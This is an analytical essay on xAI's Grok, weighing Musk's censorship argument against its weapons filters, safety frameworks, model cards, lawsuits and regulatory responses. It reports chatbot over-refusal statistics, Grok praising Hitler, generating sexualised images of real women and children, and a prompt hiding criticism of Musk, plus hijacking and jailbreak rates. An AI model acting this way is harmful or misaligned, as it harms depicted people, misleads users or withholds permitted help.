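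The claim that avoiding offence leads to lying is only partly right. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether banning handguns reduces murder. It could describe the evidence on both sides, decline to discuss the subject, or give the answer its raters like regardless of the evidence, and only the last would be a lie. A refusal can still mislead people if the chatbot gives one side's arguments but not the other's, because they may conclude that the other side has none. Musk's argument therefore works well against slanted answers and fairly well against one-sided refusals, but not against refusals in general.

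### Weapons and images of real people

When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't give anyone a false belief about chemistry. If the recipe were accurate, it would be dangerous for that reason, so making a model more truthful does not reduce this danger.

xAI seems to accept this. In the complaint, xAI describes filters that look for instructions for weapons of mass destruction as one of the value judgements that developers are free to make. Its acceptable use policy forbids people to use Grok to harm others, and it has published a safety framework. Musk's truth-seeking argument doesn't explain why a company should have any of these, so xAI must have other reasons.

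The argument also barely applies to fake images. An AI-generated sexualised picture of a real woman who never posed for it is false, so a commitment to truth would count against making it. But according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Musk complained of censorship when governments objected to Grok's sexualised images, some of which showed minors. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The fact-checking charity Full Fact answered in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* that the case was entirely about public safety and people's personal freedoms.

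Musk could reasonably defend some fake images, such as a cartoonish picture of a politician, as free expression. But that argument has nothing to do with seeking the truth, and he would still have to consider the person in the picture.

### What former employees said

In February 2026, The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quoted two unnamed people who had left the company. One claimed that Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained "because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", and said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the chatbot or the image model. The other called safety a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. He also said that many people there had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

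Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). He added that Tesla and SpaceX, which he also runs, have no safety team either.

Musk has a point, because a separate safety department can be powerless, and engineers who think about safety as they build a model may catch problems earlier. But somebody still needs the time to test a model and the authority to stop its release, and Musk doesn't name anyone at xAI in his reply who has both.

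The two accounts are anonymous, and people who leave a company may have grievances against it. The remark about censorship is one man's interpretation of what Musk thinks, and he qualified it with "in a sense". Musk's public statements are better evidence of his position. They show that he objects to political correctness in chatbots, but not that he objects to every safety measure.

A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since made similar complaints under his own name. He sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit, which gives only Kim's account.

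### Do chatbots refuse too much?

Musk's complaint about refusals had some basis when xAI was starting out. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a study of the policies of six major chatbots. The researchers also asked chatbots for the main arguments people use to defend various controversial statements, including one about transgender women. They called these statements "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may hurt members of a group but is not meant to harm them and does not count as incitement under international human rights law.

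Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of these requests. They were also generally willing to argue for one side of a question but not the other, though the researchers called their evidence for this anecdotal. The researchers chose subjects likely to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots refused ordinary requests.

When the think tank repeated the work in April 2025, it found that some chatbots had become more willing to answer. That October, it tested eight chatbots for The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), which reports that Grok 4 came first with a perfect score on contentious social and political requests. xAI cites this work in its lawsuit. Independent developers have also started tracking refusals. One of them, known as xlr8harder, built SpeechMap, a public tool that records which political requests each model declines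 (AIM Research, *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*).

A perfect score on such a test shows that a chatbot is willing to answer, but not that its answers are true. A chatbot that confidently defended any claim put to it would also score well. Musk's argument depends on truthfulness, so a low refusal rate supports only part of it.

Over-refusal is also a problem outside politics. Meta AI, for example, refused to answer many harmless questions about cybersecurity because its filters were too crude to distinguish defenders from attackers, not because Meta was trying to impose a view on the subject. Calling such refusals censorship doesn't help anyone fix them.

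### Do they lean to the left?

As evidence of political slant, xAI relies mainly on three examples. The best known is from February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of popes, Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the 1940s, and Gemini drew many of them as people of colour. This supports Musk's argument well, because Google wanted to avoid one kind of bias and ended up with a model that misrepresented history.

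The second example is a December 2025 study by the Crime Prevention Research Center, which found a liberal bias on gun control in all the major chatbots. xAI points to one of the study's questions, about whether a complete ban on guns or handguns has reduced murder in any country. Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Meta AI agreed that it has, while Grok and one other chatbot disagreed. Grok cited studies finding that after certain bans, murder rates continued an earlier trend in Australia, stayed the same in Japan and rose in Venezuela. But a few cases cannot establish that no ban has ever reduced murder. If the evidence is disputed, the most truthful answer would have been to say so.

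In the last example, a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for his car. Grok answered that he should drive, because the car has to be at the pump. The other three answered that he should walk, and xAI takes this as a sign of "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that their answers were based on the short distance and didn't account for the car. Grok gave the better answer, but readers can learn very little about the models' politics from an example that tests their reasoning.

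Developers can correct a political slant without giving up the filters that matter most for safety. According to xAI, Anthropic changed Claude's instructions in November 2025 after critics called the model too liberal. Anthropic still trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons.

Some free-speech researchers share Musk's concern about controversial opinions but don't treat safety as a form of censorship. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), who wrote about the think tank's first study, object that people now accept a total ban on anything labelled "disinformation" or "hate speech" in chatbots. They are especially worried because companies are building the same models into email, word processors and web search. But they write that child exploitation material and even existential risks "need to be firmly tackled".

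### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference. xAI argues that this covers Grok for two reasons.

xAI's first argument is that developers express their views by choosing training data, writing system prompts (instructions that a model receives with every request) and setting guardrails. It compares them to video game designers and to social media companies that decide which posts people see, both of which the Supreme Court has treated as speakers. Its second argument is that users have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by post, even though its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, users would have a right to receive Grok's output even though Grok has no rights.

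The second reason should appeal more to people who fear censorship, because it protects the reader as well as the company. But people also use chatbots' answers to make decisions. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of Grok's assessment, the harm goes beyond exposure to an opinion, and American law already forbids banks to discriminate.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers of AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That discrimination included unlawful differences in outcome that nobody had intended. Each violation could have cost a company $20,000.

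xAI says that to comply it would have had to retrain Grok or change the data it learns from. It mentions one technique, in which a developer who finds the sentence "he worked as an engineer" in the training data adds "she worked as an engineer". This wouldn't obviously teach a model to lie, since plenty of women are engineers, though enough such changes could make it misjudge how many.

xAI's better argument is about an exemption in the law. Colorado did not count differences in treatment as discrimination if their purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI says that the state was therefore favouring one view in a political dispute. The federal government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side in April 2026 and made a similar complaint, according to the Justice Department.

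No judge has yet decided who is right. The court suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and by mid-November it had not ruled, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one about transparency and consumer rights, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The privacy group EPIC thinks this may leave the court with nothing to decide, because the new law drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged.

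xAI has done worse in California. Under Assembly Bill 2013, developers of generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI says that this forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He said xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to prove a violation of its free-speech rights, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

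xAI's appeal has drawn opposition from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. It argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products. It also thinks that such laws help users make informed choices about systems whose workings large companies keep to themselves.

These cases bear on safety laws as well as political bias. If a company can refuse to summarise its training data because the First Amendment protects its silence, it could try the same argument against a law that makes it publish a safety plan. That argument is hard to reconcile with Musk's enthusiasm for regulation. Laws that require filters on weapons information may be easier to defend. Courts can uphold a law that restricts protected speech because of its content if the state proves that the law is narrowly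 tailored to a compelling interest, and preventing a chemical attack is an especially compelling one.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump took up the complaint about biased chatbots in an executive order. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "Truth-seeking" means that a model prioritises accuracy and indicates when the evidence is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer hasn't deliberately built partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay some of the costs of ending its contract.

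The order applies only to government purchasing. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A government can reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that gets history wrong, just as it can refuse to buy an inaccurate map.

But the order is not very neutral itself. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and the White House's summary does not describe any conservative equivalent that way. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots and compared it to China's state-driven approach. Few companies will build one model for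 the government and another for everyone else, so a purchasing rule can also change what the public gets.

xAI objects when Colorado uses the law to promote its own idea of fairness. The federal order puts less pressure on developers, because they can decline the business, but anyone who accepts xAI's argument should be uneasy about a government deciding which political ideas make a model untruthful. xAI has sold Grok to federal agencies since September 2025.

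### Can a private company be a censor?

A company that filters its own chatbot differs from a government that silences a critic, because people who dislike the filter can use another chatbot, such as Grok. xAI's legal argument strengthens this objection to calling filters censorship. If guardrails express a developer's views, then Google's filters are Google's speech, and a law that forced Google to remove them would raise the same free speech problem as Colorado's law.

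Musk can reply that private companies can restrict what people learn without breaking any law. If a handful of companies supply most of the world's chatbots and all of them refuse the same questions, it makes little difference to users that no government ordered the refusals.

Private filters may also pass on state censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. PBS reports that a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that major chatbots, including ones built in the United States, were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. The Board worries that developers could unintentionally spread restrictions on speech around the world. It wants them to examine how their models affect human rights and correct such problems, which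 would mean more testing before release.

Musk's xAI has suppressed criticism too. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company withdrew the instruction, and its chief engineer blamed it on a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

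This was much closer to censorship than a filter for bomb recipes, because it hid criticism of the chatbot's owner and of the president. xAI can fairly say that it corrected the mistake. It also publishes many of Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can look for similar instructions. But if one employee could make such a change, xAI had poor control over what Grok told people. Publishing the prompts also doesn't reveal what a developer did in training. The summaries that California requires would reveal a little more, and xAI is trying to avoid having to publish them.

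The published prompts also show how much xAI decides for its users. In one prompt for Grok 4.1, xAI tells Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". That may often be sensible, but xAI is making a judgement about whom to trust on behalf of all its users.

### Letting the user decide

Nous Research, an American company that publishes open-weight models called Hermes, takes the complaint about censorship further than xAI does and holds that the user should decide what a model refuses. Another of Grok's published prompts allows it to ignore a user who tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. A student who asked for only one side of a debate might therefore get a balanced essay from Grok, while a model built on Nous's principle would write the one-sided essay.

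Nous's principle works well for offensive answers, because the person who might be offended is usually the one reading them. A parent could choose a stricter chatbot and a crime novelist a looser one, and neither would have to accept Musk's view of what is true or Google's view of what is polite. The principle doesn't work for weapons or sexualised images of real people, because the people who would be harmed don't choose the settings.

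## Which filters has xAI kept, dropped and restored?

xAI has filtered requests about biological and chemical weapons since at least August 2025, although Musk objects to many other filters as censorship. It deliberately loosened Grok's limits on political and sexual content, then tightened some of them after public scandals. It also launched two major models without a safety report, which an objection to censorship doesn't explain.

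### The weapons filters

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), published that February, listed refusal training and filters among the safeguards the company might use, and left the tests and thresholds to a later version. xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for that version, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). The company set out its rules in a *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August (xAI, 2025).

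With SecureBio and other specialists, xAI identified five steps at which someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would need help:

- planning the weapon;
- getting round controls on supplies and equipment;
- acquiring or producing the pathogen or chemical;
- understanding what makes a pathogen more contagious or deadly;
- carrying out laboratory methods, such as growing a virus in animal cells.

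A separate AI program monitors conversations for these subjects and returns a short refusal when it finds one. Because it looks for topics, it can also block a vaccine researcher. xAI therefore reserves the right to make exceptions for vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, and for information that is easy to find online.

For hacking, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", under which it trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show a clear intent to commit a serious crime. xAI said it did not add a topic filter because outside tests had found Grok worse at hacking than a human professional, and because few topics in cybersecurity are useful only to attackers.

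None of these rules depends on whether an answer offends anybody. Musk can therefore keep them and still call political filters censorship.

### Thresholds that came and went

xAI set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares the answers a model gives under pressure to lie with the beliefs it states when asked neutrally.

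The second condition is surprisingly loose for a company that considers truth-seeking the best path to safety. A model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass, and Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophes a misaligned model might cause.

Even so, Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI broke its own rules with Grok Code Fast 1, which it released shortly after the framework.

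xAI (2025) kept both thresholds when it reissued the framework in December to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. xAI (2026) then rewrote it in June, borrowing terms from the EU's code of practice, which it had signed in part. The new version says more about hacking and adds the danger that people could use a model to manipulate others on a large scale. xAI also promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the numbers are gone, so outsiders can no longer tell which result would stop a release.

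xAI is not alone in this. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the frameworks of five leading companies, including xAI, as fuller than before but sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers.

### Models first, safety reports later

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. The company said it had tested the model internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It published the results six weeks later, on the same day as the framework.

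xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows why the delay mattered. Without safeguards, Grok 4 scored at least 60 per cent on a test of practical virology on which human experts average 22.1 per cent. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and said it had put weapons filters on all its products. It may have had some of them in place at launch, but the card describes Grok as it was in August.

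The card also shows how much xAI relied on Grok's system prompt. Adding the refusal policy to the prompt greatly reduced the number of harmful requests that Grok answered, and other instructions made it lie less and treat political subjects more evenly. Editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour quickly and with little effort, but the change is also easy to undo, as xAI had discovered in July.

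Later cards report similar tests, though xAI may have changed the details:

| Model | Harmful chat requests answered | Harmful tasks accepted as an agent | Successful attempts to hijack the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 5–7% | 4–14% | 1–5% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 30% | 33% |

The ranges for Grok 4.1, from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), cover versions with and without step-by-step reasoning. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending emails, and a hijacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Chat refusals held up well, but on these figures the protections for agents got much worse. xAI says in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it will look into further measures for agents, such as real-time monitoring. It doesn't defend the higher rate as free speech, which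 would be hard because a model that carries out a fraud is doing more than expressing an opinion.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceXAI. In July, a year after Grok 4, it launched Grok 4.5, which Musk called "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 without a model card* reported that this launch, too, came without any safety results. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* afterwards.

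Devin Kim alleges in his lawsuit that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety. xAI's first framework, from August 2025, had promised that employees could report breaches of it anonymously and that xAI would protect them from retaliation. If Kim's account is true and his concerns included such breaches, xAI broke that promise within weeks. Musk's remark that safety is everyone's job was a reply to other former employees, made four months before Kim sued, so it doesn't address his claim. The June 2026 framework leaves out the promise about retaliation, though nothing shows that xAI removed it because of the lawsuit. California law separately protects some employees who report dangers.

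### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok also runs as an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly to people who mention it. In May 2025 the account repeatedly brought up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Edser recalls in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* that xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" of Grok's instructions. The company also began publishing its prompts for Grok.

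In early July xAI itself added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Separately, an update to the software behind Grok's X account restored some old instructions, which told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

On 8 July Grok's account repeated antisemitic tropes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July.

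xAI gave a fuller explanation in an apology on 12 July. It said the old instructions had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts to keep its replies engaging. xAI removed the instructions and said the language model itself was not the cause.

xAI's account is more convincing than Musk's because it blames the company's own instructions instead of its users. The instruction about offending people follows directly from Musk's view that political correctness makes chatbots dishonest. That view does not explain the instruction to match a post's tone, because a chatbot that copies the mood of whoever is talking to it is not seeking the truth. It also does not explain why xAI failed to notice old instructions in an update before the public did.

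The block on hate speech is also awkward for Musk. xAI reacted to offensive posts with the kind of filter that he usually opposes.

### The "edit image" button

By May 2025, Grok would remove the clothes from photographs of women on request, according to Çelebi's report. That August, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos. Just before Christmas, it added an "edit image" button to X that let users alter any picture on the network, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

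Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes people using Grok to undress women, celebrities and politicians in ordinary photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok also generated images that undressed children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm.

xAI already had rules against this. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the creation of child sexual abuse material is among the crimes that the company tests whether Grok will help with. But a model can refuse every written request in such a test while an image tool in the same product does what it was supposed to prevent.

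The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued in 2023. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

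Vergnolle cites the second figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the method doesn't support "at least". An estimate of 23,000 implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers also had to judge ages from pictures, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material. *The New York Times* gave a lower total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two totals differ partly because they cover different periods and people. Even the lower total is very large, and the sample would have to be badly wrong for the number of images of children to fall below the thousands.

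### The restrictions

At first Musk put the responsibility on users. On 3 January 2026 he warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. When the British government threatened action, he said that critics wanted "any excuse for censorship". *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January.

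X restricted the feature in two stages. On 9 January it let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account. Fewer people could then misuse the feature, and they were easier to identify, but subscribers could go on as before. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also said it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal.

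Musk said the same day that Grok's principle was to obey the law of each country or state, and that its adult mode should show partial nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people. This distinction is sensible and much narrower than his remark about censorship. He could have applied it before adding the button, since the difference between real and imaginary people was clear without a new law.

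The restrictions did not work reliably. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and X account that month, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failing moderation.

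xAI improved its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected abuse. xAI says in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it met with the centre and then resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January with more complete information. It now includes users' internet addresses, as well as names and contact details where it has them. This helps the police find offenders, but only after somebody has tried to make an image.

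### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok within weeks of blocking it, after X promised safeguards.

In Britain, Ofcom began its investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International. It also found that some people could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its systems to block them. Ofcom will now concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints.

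The European Commission began its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle notes that X's risk reports did not mention Grok. In early December she still described the investigation as a test of whether the law could be enforced.

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned selling or using AI systems to make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools. The ban matters for xAI because its January restrictions were voluntary, and it could have withdrawn them once public attention moved on.

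California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop.

### Grok 4.6 and the current modes

Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August 2026 with a detailed model card, unlike Grok 4 and Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused every dangerous request in the company's biology and chemistry tests and every request in its child-safety test. The model complied with 0.04 per cent of ordinary jailbreak attempts. On StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks, it complied with 3.9 per cent, up from 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.5.

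The card reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful or ambiguous requests on a hacking test, while the rival models complied with between 22.8 and 35.7 per cent. Grok refused none of the harmless requests. SpaceXAI designed the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so the comparison probably favours Grok. Still, few people would expect a critic of filters to boast that its model refuses more than its competitors' models do.

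An outside test gives some support to the biology results. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the model would help to neutralise a virus but not to redesign it. Nearly all the refusals came from Grok's own reasoning rather than a separate filter, and they did not reduce its performance on LatchBio's other tests. In a news post, xAI says that Grok was the only model to score above 50 per cent both at refusing disguised dangerous tasks and at completing routine ones. Still, 50 per cent is a low threshold for spotting a disguised weapon project.

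In August 2025 xAI had weapons filters on all its products, but in the card it says that Grok 4.6 has extra filters only "on some deployment surfaces". xAI also claims that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, although the June framework gives no figures for these thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, about three times the experts' average, so readers would need to know the threshold to judge this claim.

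Grok 4.6 produces only text and was not yet in the consumer app or on X at launch, so its card does not cover the image tools that caused the scandal. The spicy mode also remained available after the scandal, and SpaceX listed it among the risks to investors when preparing to sell shares in 2026, as Edser reported. The next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training on 10 November, when Musk announced a limited rollout for later that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

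### Principle, cost or haste?

| What xAI did | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Kept throughout | Filters and refusals for biological and chemical weapons; refusals of written requests for child abuse material |
| Loosened on principle | Limits on political offence; limits on sexual images of imaginary adults |
| Added or restored under pressure | Blocking of hate speech on X; limits on editing photographs of real people; stricter age checks on X |
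| Weakened without a stated principle | Safety reports at launch; numerical thresholds; refusals by agents in Grok 4.20 |

Musk's censorship argument explains the second row well. xAI announced and defended those changes, as one would expect of a company acting on a belief. The argument is also compatible with the first row, because withholding a recipe for a nerve agent does not suppress an opinion.

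Opposition to censorship doesn't explain the last row. Publishing test results censors nobody, and a company devoted to truth should want to publish them. Haste better explains Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, which xAI launched while racing competitors that had larger safety teams. The complete card for Grok 4.6 came only five weeks after Grok 4.5 launched, so xAI could produce one on time when it chose to.

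The photographs are the hardest case to explain. Cost is a poor explanation, because X announced a block within three weeks of adding the button and could have tried one in May 2025. Haste may explain why the button appeared without a block. But by early January xAI knew what people were doing with it, and its first response was to restrict the feature to paying customers. If haste were the only reason, xAI would have switched the button off while it worked on a solution. Musk may have been slower to do that because he suspected his critics wanted censorship and because the feature was popular.

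## How did Meta, Mistral and xAI answer the same requests?

Between May 2024 and September 2026, governments and a competitor asked leading AI developers to accept four sets of safety measures. Meta, Mistral and xAI all gave the same answer only once, at Seoul.

| Request | Meta | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
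| Call to slow frontier development, September 2026 | Rejected a coordinated slowdown | Rejected it | Musk endorsed it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Not a signatory | Signed |

### The promise made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Each company also had to publish its rules in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

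Companies could easily accept this, whatever they believed, because each one chose its own thresholds. A developer of open models could set them high enough to keep publishing weights, and xAI could leave offensive answers out of its framework.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, in time for the summit. xAI published a draft that month but did not set thresholds until August. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework. Mensch thought application makers should be responsible for safety, which might explain why he saw little use in one, but he had promised it anyway. A shortage of money is a poor excuse, because writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model.

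### What the EU asked for

The EU's AI Act is law, unlike the Seoul commitments. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk, open or closed, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

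The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and keeps it up to date. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it sets measurable levels of risk and works out realistic ways the harm could happen. Before release, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases it must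 also bring in outside evaluators.

A company can do all this and still publish a model's weights. The chapter requires protection against theft only until the weights are public. But safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and the company must consider its release plans when choosing them. A developer that relied on refusal training alone would struggle to meet this standard for a dangerous open model. Meta's own framework set a similar standard, so the company had little basis for objecting to this part on principle.

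### Three answers to the code

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainties (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said that the code went further than the AI Act and could slow AI progress in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). He did not argue that the code was incompatible with open weights.

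Mistral also objected to the AI Act. It had joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone the law for two years, The Decoder reported. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed all three chapters of the code.

Mistral had good practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). According to *AI Act* (2025), by the law firm UGGC Avocats, companies that didn't sign would still have to obey the law and find another way to prove that they did, and the Commission had warned them of stricter checks. Mistral's signature is therefore better evidence that it found the code tolerable than that it wanted one.

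xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the safety chapter. "xAI supports AI safety", the company said in a statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quoted. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The European Commission notes that xAI must still show by other means that it meets its legal duties on both subjects.

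xAI later borrowed some of the code's language for its own framework, but at the same time it removed its numerical thresholds. That does not prove that xAI broke the code, because companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and then only in some cases. xAI may have given the office figures that it keeps from the public. Mistral, too, may have sent the office a framework that nobody else has seen. That could satisfy the code, but at Seoul Mistral promised to publish one.

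Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These powers also cover Meta, which gave up the advantages of signing.

### Why could an opponent of filters sign?

The safety chapter is mostly about catastrophes, and xAI already accepted filters on weapons information. Musk objects to censorship of political and offensive answers, which the chapter mostly does not address.

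Harmful manipulation is the most likely source of conflict. A regulator who worries that a chatbot is changing people's political beliefs might ask its developer to restrict what the chatbot says, and Musk would probably call that censorship. But xAI has warned that whoever controls the leading models could quietly change what people believe. A rule against doing this secretly would protect the users xAI says it wants to protect, as long as regulators don't treat every unwelcome opinion as manipulation.

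Mensch has expressed the same fear. In February 2026 he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as mostly a distraction and said AI's real danger was its influence on how people think and vote, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026). He named ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as possible tools of thought control. Mistral and xAI could therefore both support this part of the code while disagreeing about which company's chatbot most needs it.

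### The call to slow down together

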